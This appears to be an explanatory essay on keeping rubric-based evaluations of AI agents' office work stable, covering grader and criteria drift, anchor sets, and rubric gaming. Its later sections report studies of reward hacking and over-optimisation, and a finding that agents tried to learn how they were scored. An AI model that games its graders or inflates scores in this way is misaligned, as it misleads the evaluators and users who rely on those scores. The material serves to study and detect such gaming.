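| The link to older results | All of January's files regraded, with the old scores still available |
| The anchor, if the scores are Elo ratings | The exact model version or set of human deliverables, and its fixed rating |

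## How standards drift when nobody decides to change them

A version note can list only the changes that evaluators decided to make, but a standard can also change while the rubric stays the same. Graders may start to read a criterion differently, get tired, or hand the work to stricter colleagues. A developer may also update the model behind an automated grader without telling anyone.

### Criteria that people discover by grading

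People need criteria to grade an output, but they also discover their criteria by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the term *criteria drift* for the way people's criteria change because of the outputs they grade. The team observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

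EvalGen starts with the developer's instruction to the model. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each either a short program or an instruction for an AI grader. While the checks run, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

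Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before settling on criteria, and the other seven began with the criteria.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those that listed mostly proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure whether this broke the rule against hashtags. Two others interpreted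 that rule in opposite ways, but EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the # character.

Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault usually improves a rubric. Loosening a criterion from "all" to "most" is harder to judge, because it may correct a rule that was too strict or lower the standard to whatever the AI model happened to produce. After reading thirty merger models with a few typed-in results, a banker could likewise start to accept "mostly formulas".

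Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, and compare graders to courts, which keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. Their study is too short to show this, since only three participants went back to revise their criteria in a second round. The outputs were also a few lines long. Even if criteria never fully settle, they only need to stay the same for as long as an evaluation's scores are being compared.

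Later tools build on the finding more than they test it. *RubricCraft* (2026) derives criteria from the differences between solutions to the same task. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that also derives criteria from outputs, and argues that people have to compare outputs with different scores to see which criteria separate higher scores from lower ones.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested what happens when AI models revise a rubric freely. One rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports at the start. After Claude Opus revised it, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The revised rubrics caught many more of the faults that the original was not written to catch, but they were useless because they failed nearly all correct work. With a different starting rubric, Opus deleted an open-ended check for completeness because it was "vague", and the rubric then missed most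 of the faults of this kind that it had caught before.

In a related experiment, a model's own tests did not reveal that a rubric was faulty. The model wrote 72 test reports, decided which should pass, and revised the rubric whenever a grader disagreed. The grader agreed on at least 71 of the 72 in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the reports that were correct. The model had written its good examples to fit its own mistaken standard. Reports with independently settled verdicts exposed the mistake, so an evaluator needs some of these before letting a person or a model revise a rubric.

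A rubric frozen before anyone has graded with it will probably contain mistakes. For example, it might require a source for every assumption in a merger model, and so fail a good model because one growth rate came from the client's own request.

Scores can't show a trend in the quality of agents' work if graders keep revising the rubric. Suppose a team grades 100 workbooks in January and 100 in June. In each batch, 40 workbooks give a source for every assumption and another 20 give one for most. If the graders require a source for every assumption in January but only for most by June, the number that pass rises from 40 to 60 with no improvement in the work. The same shift in the middle of one batch would favour whichever agent's files came last, so it's a good idea to shuffle the files.

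### When bad work becomes rare

Graders' standards may also change with how much bad work they see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots and was 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

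The first group judged the last 200 dots much as it had judged the first 200. The second group, for whom blue dots became rare, began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

The effect appeared again in a second experiment, with 39 students, even though the researchers told the second group that blue dots would become less common. In a third, with 91 students, they asked some to answer consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The effect persisted in both groups. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

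The last experiment is closest to grading office work. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This may also apply to people who grade agents' deliverables, though that is an inference. Suppose half of an agent's workbooks were once unusable, and now only 6% are. A grader might start to reject workbooks for clumsy layouts they would have accepted before, and the acceptance rate would then understate the agent's improvement. The risk is probably greater for a criterion such as "ready for a client" than for one such as "earnings per share change when the purchase price changes."

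Research on other tasks often finds the opposite effect. As *How one block of trials influences the next* explains, people who search images for signs of disease tend to miss a larger share of cases when the disease is rare, and usually raise fewer false alarms. Graders who behaved this way would accept a larger share of the bad workbooks when those were rare, making the acceptance rate too high.

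The closest direct test with people who label data for AI supports this second possibility. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed how students classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because voting reinforces a mistake that most voters make.

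The team then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform also mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they labeled those correctly. When 50% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells. Evaluators could likewise include plenty of bad work in graders' practice files, even if agents now produce little of it.

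Feedback may help to explain why the two lines of research disagree. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. People who grade deliverables seldom get this feedback. However, the students in the first blood-cell study had feedback only during practice and still missed many cancerous cells, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

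Evaluators could use 50 borderline workbooks to test whether the surrounding files affect graders' decisions. Half the graders would see the workbooks among mostly bad files and the other half among mostly good ones. A difference in how often the two groups accepted the 50 would show the direction and size of the effect.

### Human graders who become stricter or more lenient

Researchers who study examinations call a grader *severe* for giving lower marks than other graders would give the same work, and *lenient* for giving higher ones. *Grader drift* is a change over time in how strictly a grader applies the same rubric.

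Drift is hard to measure in an ordinary exam, because later candidates may be better or worse than earlier ones. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, avoided this problem in an exam for medical students. Examiners marked live students and, in between, videos of earlier performances. Some saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. Both groups watched the same performances, so the 1.3-point difference came from the examiners. The exam's scores as a whole, however, showed no steady decline.

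The direction of drift isn't predictable. Yeates and colleagues describe an earlier study in which marks rose by 0.88% at each station of a clinical exam, or 8.8% over ten stations. The researchers suspected that tired examiners had become more lenient. In another exam, marks fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students. Both studies used only live candidates, so the students' performance may have changed as well as the examiners' standards.

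Examiners can also mark a performance down because the ones before it were good. In earlier experiments, this contrast effect made a 31% difference to pass-or-fail decisions on borderline candidates. Yeates and colleagues found no sign of it in their exam. One possible reason is that these examiners had prompts specific to each task and knew the correct diagnosis. If so, detailed criteria could also help someone grading a mediocre slide deck after several excellent ones.

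Individual graders can drift without changing the average. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed essay graders over five periods and found that they moved towards the mean. The total effect can also be small. In a study described by Measurement Inc., a company that scores school tests, drift between rounds of testing changed students' final scores by less than one point. A small team that grades agents' work could drift further if it doesn't train and monitor its graders as large exam programmes do.

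Staff turnover can change a team's standard even if no grader becomes stricter or more lenient. Suppose three graders, given the same files, would accept 40%, 50% and 60% of them, an average of 50%. If the most lenient grader leaves and the replacement would accept 40%, the average falls to about 43%.

### Updates to automated graders

An automated grader doesn't get tired, but its developer can replace it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models give each of the same 977 Portuguese exam essays a mark out of 1,000, and compared five newer models with their predecessors.

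| Change of grader | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

An evaluator who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see marks fall by 133 points even if the essays were no worse. Averaging several marks from the new model wouldn't correct this, because they would all tend to be too low.

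These versions had separate names, so an evaluator could at least know about the switch. But several of the names could later point to a different version, so Sunkavalli had the graders mark the same 12 essays repeatedly to check that they hadn't changed during the study. Sonnet 4 never marked the English essays because the provider withdrew it partway through.

### Checking the standard with old deliverables

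An *anchor set* is a fixed set of old deliverables that graders regrade at intervals. The deliverables don't change, so a lasting change in their marks must come from the grading.

Exam programmes have long used this method. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what US school students know. By its own account, it gives current scorers some answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers answers to reading questions that nine-year-olds gave in 2012 and scorers marked again in 2020.

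In an evaluation of agents, the old files should look like current work. Evaluators can remove dates and model names, although an experienced grader may still recognise an older model's style. Evaluators should also spread the anchors through each session. If graders marked them all at the end of the day, the result could reflect tiredness, as it may have with some of the medical examiners.

Suppose evaluators mix 40 randomly chosen old deliverables into this month's work. Graders accepted 20 of them the first time and accept 14 now.

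| | Accepted now | Rejected now |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at first | 12 | 8 |
| Rejected at first | 2 | 18 |

The acceptance rate has fallen by 15 points, from 50% to 35%. The *exact McNemar test* shows how easily this could happen by chance. It ignores the 30 files whose verdict stayed the same and looks at the 10 that changed. If the standard hasn't moved, each of the 10 was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

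*p* = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

A result this uneven would therefore turn up about one time in nine without any drift, so it doesn't establish that the graders have become stricter, though they may have. The true shift could be anything from almost nothing to about 30 points. With 40 anchors, the evaluators had less than an even chance of detecting a real 15-point shift at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, they would need roughly 90 anchors, assuming a quarter of the verdicts changed, as happened here.

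Automated graders allow more precise checks because they can give each file a score instead of a yes or no. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the usual paired tests can mislead when evaluators choose the anchors by their original scores. Suppose graders accept 20% of all files, and their standard never changes. Because they are inconsistent, they accept only 60% of the accepted files when they grade them again, along with 10% of the rejected ones. The overall rate is still 20% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%).

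If the evaluators pick 20 accepted and 20 rejected files as anchors, the graders will typically accept 12 of the first group and 2 of the second. The number accepted falls from 20 to 14, as in the table, although the graders' standards haven't drifted. Choosing the anchors at random avoids this. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another solution for programmes where two people graded the work originally. For the files that the first grader accepted, for instance, evaluators can compare the second grader's original acceptance rate with graders' acceptance rate now.

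But checking more often also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run four separate times, raises at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that retesting an automated grader after every new result, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li uses a method based on betting instead. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each regraded anchor, betting that the grader has changed. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks. Li sets thresholds higher than 20 units because several of these bets run at once.

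The same anchors help show whether a falling score comes from the agent or the grader. They are old files with fixed human grades, so a worse agent can't affect them, but a changed grader can score them differently from the humans. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Stricter grading instructions also set off the alarm for the product, but the method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

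The automated grader for the Remote Labor Index overrated newer models. Evaluators can't detect this kind of error using only old anchor deliverables, so they need to add current ones, graded by people, and keep the old ones for comparison.

### When to revise and when to freeze

Some drift is learning rather than error, as when a grader discovers a serious fault that nobody had foreseen. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that adds criteria as a model's answers expose new weaknesses. The new criteria required evidence and practical advice more often than the original human-written rubrics did, and some penalised answers that listed too much. A language model made this comparison, so the finding shows that the rubrics became broader but not that people would prefer the resulting grades.

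Evaluators can allow this learning without losing the trend if they revise and score at separate times. NAEP does something similar. NCES, the government agency responsible for it, says that a committee reviews the scoring guides against students' answers before their first full use, and that the guides rarely change afterward.

To test merger models, the evaluators could start with a pilot. One participant in the EvalGen study thought everyone should look at at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The pilot files should come from several agents, because graders who see only weak work will learn only its faults. The graders would revise the criteria and mark the pilot files again until further revisions hardly changed the verdicts. The evaluators would not publish the pilot scores.

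They then freeze the rubric, the threshold, the grading instructions and the exact version of any automated grader for the scored period, which might last three months. A grader who thinks a criterion is wrong still applies it as written, but logs a proposed change with the file that prompted it and the verdict they would have given. This would have helped the EvalGen participant who twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, because the log would have kept their real opinion while the official grade followed the rule.

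The evaluators add accepted changes to the next version of the rubric and regrade some old files to measure the effect. But if the rubric contains a plain mistake, such as the wrong earnings per share, they should correct it at once and regrade every file graded while it was there, since nobody meant to require the wrong answer.

The log can also help distinguish learning from drift. If several graders independently propose a ban on hidden rows after seeing different agents' files, they have probably found a gap in the rubric. If they ask to relax the rule on formulas only after a week of grading one agent that types in results instead of calculating them, they may be getting used to that agent's faults.

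## How a known rubric gets gamed, and what limits it

A frozen rubric keeps grading consistent but gives developers a fixed target. If they know the rubric, they can improve the qualities it lists and neglect the rest. The score then stops tracking what stakeholders want, even though the graders haven't changed. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control.

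The law applies to rubrics because a rubric lists only part of what a stakeholder values. Suppose a banker's opinion of a merger model depends 60% on qualities in the rubric and 40% on qualities nobody wrote down, such as whether the assumptions make sense for the industry. A developer releases three versions of an agent.

| Version | Listed qualities (the rubric score) | Unlisted qualities | Value to the banker |
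|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Third | 90 | 5 | 56 |

The second version is 10 points better than the first, though its rubric score is 30 points higher. The third has the highest score but is worse than the second. *Gaming* means raising the score without a matching rise in the quality stakeholders care about. A developer could end up with the third version without cheating, just by keeping every change that raises the score.

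Developers can game a known rubric by training a model on rubric scores, by adjusting an agent to suit a published test, or by reporting the best of several results. METR found that in one 2026 evaluation, the agents themselves tried to learn how they were scored.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Rubrics extend it to work that has no answer key.

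In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on questions about medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In another, the grader read all the criteria and gave one mark from 1 to 10.

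The single mark worked best overall. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, it led to scores up to 31% higher than training on marks given without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The smaller gain is better evidence against gaming because multiple-choice questions have right answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

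In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and reported a 5.2% gain on open-ended tests after training on about 5,000 examples. So training on rubrics can improve a model, at least at first.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Later studies graded their models throughout training by a standard not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a different collection.

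Both scores rose at first. On hard medical questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger grader may have its own biases, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it wouldn't make that curve fall while the other rose. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. They had found the same rise and fall in 2023 when a learned model of quality, instead of a rubric, supplied the reward.

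A better grader solves part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Across all the runs, 36% of the mistaken passes were for criteria with several parts, which is another reason to split such criteria.

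Even the copy trained with the stronger grader got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure. The panel of three models used the rubric to compare this copy's medical answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

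The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or faults were absent. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their panel consists of AI models, which may share a bias against long answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar decline on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training. After training on medical rubrics, a small model's score on HealthBench's usual criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the doctors' separate criteria, which measure whether an answer gets the main decision right for the person asking, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. It failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral must not be buried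 in text.

In the same study, however, training on writing tasks raised the comparable score by 16 points, and two AI graders almost always preferred the trained model's writing. An average can also hide a decline in one quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores for some qualities fell steadily as the total rose.

Nobody knows all of a grader's biases, so it is hard to tell exactly when gaming starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases so that they could see when a model began to exploit them.

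### Training agents on bankers' tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small models that answer questions in text. Lau and colleagues trained models to produce deliverables and saw no gaming. They trained two small versions of Qwen 3 on 80 of the *BankerToolBench* tasks, with the rubric score as the reward, and held out the other 20. They tried training with Dr. GRPO, which favours attempts that score above the average for their task, and with DPO, which contrasts a task's best attempt with its worst.

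| Model | Held-out score before training | After Dr. GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3% | 12% | 14% |

The trained models used their tools more often, and the researchers found no sign of gaming when they inspected the attempts. But they say they can't rule it out, because the grader sometimes marks a criterion as met when the file doesn't meet it.

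The results on the held-out tasks show that the models hadn't merely memorised the other 80, but the files may still not have become better by a banker's standard. The same grader and the same kind of rubric produced both the reward and the final score, so a habit that this grader scored highly would have raised both.

The scores are also very low. More than half of the attempts collected for training scored zero, and the models often failed to produce a usable file. Such a model can raise its score a lot just by delivering a file. The grader wrongly passed 18.6% of unmet criteria in its earlier test. At that rate, an agent that delivered files for 70% of the tasks and met none of the criteria would still score about 13%. The grader probably makes fewer mistakes on very poor files, so the models most likely learned something useful, but the scores alone aren't enough to show this.

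Unlike a weak agent, a strong one has already earned the easy points, so it may find it easier to exploit the grader's mistakes than to meet the remaining criteria. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the decline came only after 240 steps of real improvement. A better test would be to train an agent that already scores 50 or 60, then have bankers compare its files from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

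*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) provides stronger evidence that rubric training can help agents. Researchers trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, on simulated customer-support work, and it improved by 11.4 percentage points on held-out tasks. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three unrelated tests, one of which includes managing servers and grading coursework. A model that had only learned to satisfy one grader would be unlikely to improve on all of these. But GLM 4.6 went through the training tasks only once, so training may have stopped before over-optimisation began.

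### Tuning an agent to a published test

Developers can also raise a score without retraining the model by editing its harness. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that automate this. An AI model proposes changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory, runs the changed agent on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps the changes that score best. After many rounds, the harness may contain changes that suit only those tasks or that scored well by luck.

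The team used four existing methods to tune a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. All four did well on those tasks, but they kept little of the gain on GDPval, *APEX-Agents* and JobBench, another test of office work, and several scored below the original agent.

Xia and colleagues' own method limits how much can change in each round and uses a second model to reject changes that refer to particular tasks or answers. It also measures how much the unchanged agent's score varies by chance, so that small differences count for less. With this method, the agent gained only 1.1 points on the tuning tasks but at least 3.5 on each of the other three tests. A gain on one published test could come from a better agent or from a closer fit to that test, so it is more convincing if it also appears on tests the developer didn't tune for.

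### Choosing which result to report

A developer can report a higher score without changing the agent by running it several times and choosing the best result. For *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) ran ten models eight times each on 400 tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine. A model's score on the same task had a standard deviation of about 9 points across runs.

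If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of eight results is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the best attempt at every task would therefore add about 13 points to a model's score. Taking the best complete run would add much less, because luck mostly averages out over many tasks. The standard deviation of a whole run would be

9 ÷ √400 = 0.45 points,

so the best of eight runs would add about 0.6. On a test with only 20 tasks, it would add about 2.9, which is more than the gap between the two leading models in the study.

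Bencheck and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the average of all eight runs. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tries eight equally good versions of an agent and publishes only the highest score. These figures show how much such selection could raise a score, not how often developers do it. Readers can judge a result better if the developer states how many runs and versions came before it.

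### Keeping tasks and rubrics private

Developers can't tune an agent to tasks and rubrics they have never seen. Bencheck and colleagues keep their 400 tasks private and publish another 100 as examples. They graded ten models on both sets in the same way, and nine scored higher on the private tasks. The average difference across all ten was six points.

The public tasks were new, so comparing scores on public and private tasks can't yet show whether keeping tasks private prevents gaming, but it gives later comparisons a baseline. One model scored 11.9 points higher on the private tasks and another scored 1.2 points higher on the public ones, so a small advantage on public tasks is weak evidence of gaming.

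Lau and colleagues have also made private tasks, both to check whether models have been fitted to the published ones and to update the test. But private tasks don't help if their rubrics have the same gaps as the public ones. For example, a model trained to write long answers will do well on any rubric that rewards coverage and ignores length. Private tasks may also stop being secret once evaluators send them to a developer's servers, unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

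Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Aich and colleagues needed access to the rubrics for GDPval and Terminal-Bench to find that some gave more points to less essential criteria. Similar faults in a private test could go unnoticed for years. The test's owner could reduce the risk by letting independent experts inspect a random sample of its rubrics in confidence.

### Penalties and critical criteria

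Evidence is mixed on whether adding criteria that penalise faults helps when rubrics mostly list what to include. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with and without such penalties, and it scored 37.2% on HealthBench both times. They suggest that the penalties, which an AI model had written, were too generic, because predicting a model's most serious mistakes takes expertise.

Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what its rubrics penalised by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and grading them again. Removing the most important advice lowered the ordinary weighted score by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky medical test did not lower it at all. The paper then grouped the criteria and gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. Under this version, recommending the needless test lowered the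 score by 5.8 points. Evaluators of office work could run the same check by damaging a good deliverable in a way that a stakeholder would mind and seeing whether its score falls.

The team also trained models with several ways of combining the criteria.

| Reward used in training | Score on the doctors' separate criteria | Usual HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
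| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with cancelling conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion worth 5 points always adds 5. Suppose three such criteria form a group worth 15 points, which a model earns only by meeting all three. If the criteria are independent, meeting one of them adds 15 points multiplied by the chance of meeting the other two. If that chance is 20% for each, the gain is

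15 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 points.

If it is 90% for each, the gain is about 12 points. An easy point is worth little by itself, so the model has more reason to work on whatever is missing. A critical criterion applies the same principle to a whole deliverable.

None of these rewards brought the score on the doctors' criteria back to 54.1. Models could still earn points by adding material to satisfy more groups. The cancelling conditions accounted for only 2.3 points, which could be chance variation between training runs. Training a model to imitate good example answers, without rubric rewards, raised the score to 66.3 but lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice science test by about five points.

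Strict rules also provide less signal for training. When the team put all the criteria into one group, every answer in about two-thirds of the sets got the same reward, so training couldn't favor the better answers in those sets. Evaluators also have trouble telling agents apart when almost all of them fail a critical criterion, as happened with *BankerToolBench*.

### Changing the rubric in response to new failures

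A fixed rubric can become easier to exploit as a model changes. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes training a model to write long research reports, points out that fixed rubrics don't adapt when the model finds new evidence or behaves in new ways. It addresses this by letting the rubrics change during training.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further. At each training step, a grader compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the model's answer seems to have exploited a criterion, the grader rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks the prohibition gets zero. Otherwise, the grader finds the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion. The method focuses on the highest-scoring answers because a rubric is most open to gaming when it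 can't distinguish excellent work from work that merely scores well.

This method was the only one tested whose answers kept improving relative to GPT-4.1's over 300 training steps, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1's answers had also guided the training, so a comparison with answers not used in training would be stronger evidence.

The method needs a reliable reference for every task, which is expensive when a banker takes five hours to make one. The rubric can also grow until its criteria conflict and the grader makes more mistakes. Li and colleagues describe this as a weakness of earlier methods that only add criteria. In an evaluation, any new criteria would have to wait for the next version of the rubric.

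An approach that needs fewer resources is to hide some of the criteria. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of them at each training step, so that no single shortcut would be rewarded every time. With half of the criteria hidden, the average score from the stronger grader late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% under the full rubric. In medicine, the figures were 30.1% and 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, so it could be combined with this one.

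### Checks by people who did not write the rubric

Gaming is easiest to detect with a standard that developers haven't trained on or tuned to. The panel of AI models that judged without a rubric revealed a decline that the rubric score had hidden, and so did the doctors' separate criteria, which AI models also applied. For office work, the natural judges are professionals who have never seen the rubric.

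Lau and colleagues collected ratings of this kind from 21 bankers, but only for two models at one point in time. Repeating the ratings with each new generation of agents would show whether a given score still means the same thing. Suppose bankers would use 40% of the files that score above 80 this year but only 25% next year. Either agents have become better at earning points that bankers don't value, or bankers have become stricter. An anchor set would help distinguish these explanations.

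These checks take experts' time, and experts overlook things, as the bankers did with typed-in values. An agent tuned to please hurried reviewers could learn to produce workbooks that look good but don't recalculate. To guard against this, evaluators could ask a second group of experts to write their own criteria without seeing the first group's. If an agent's score rises on the published list but not on the second one, its developer has probably tuned it to the published list.

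### Evaluations by firms with something to sell

Many evaluations of professional work come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cognition sell agents and publish tests or scores that include their own products, so they benefit when those products score well. Handshake AI, which supported *BankerToolBench* and employs most of its team, sells experts' work to AI developers as training data, as do Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Snorkel AI. These companies benefit when agents score badly and when training on experts' rubrics appears to help.

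Some results go against these interests. OpenAI's first GDPval results ranked a Claude model above OpenAI's own models, and Cognition's SWE-2 fell from third to sixth when the company revised FrontierCode. Scale AI researchers promoted rubric scores as rewards in 2025, and in 2026 their colleagues published two of the clearest demonstrations of over-optimisation. Coming from Scale AI makes those findings more credible, although the company sells training data and could also profit from demand for better rubrics.

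Lau and colleagues published their tasks, rubrics and grader, so another team can rerun the test or dispute a criterion. Publication also makes it easier to tune an agent to the test. Keeping a test private limits this, but outsiders then have to rely on its owner. A firm choosing an agent can avoid some of this reliance by keeping twenty or thirty of its own past jobs private and asking the staff who would use the work to judge the agent's attempts.
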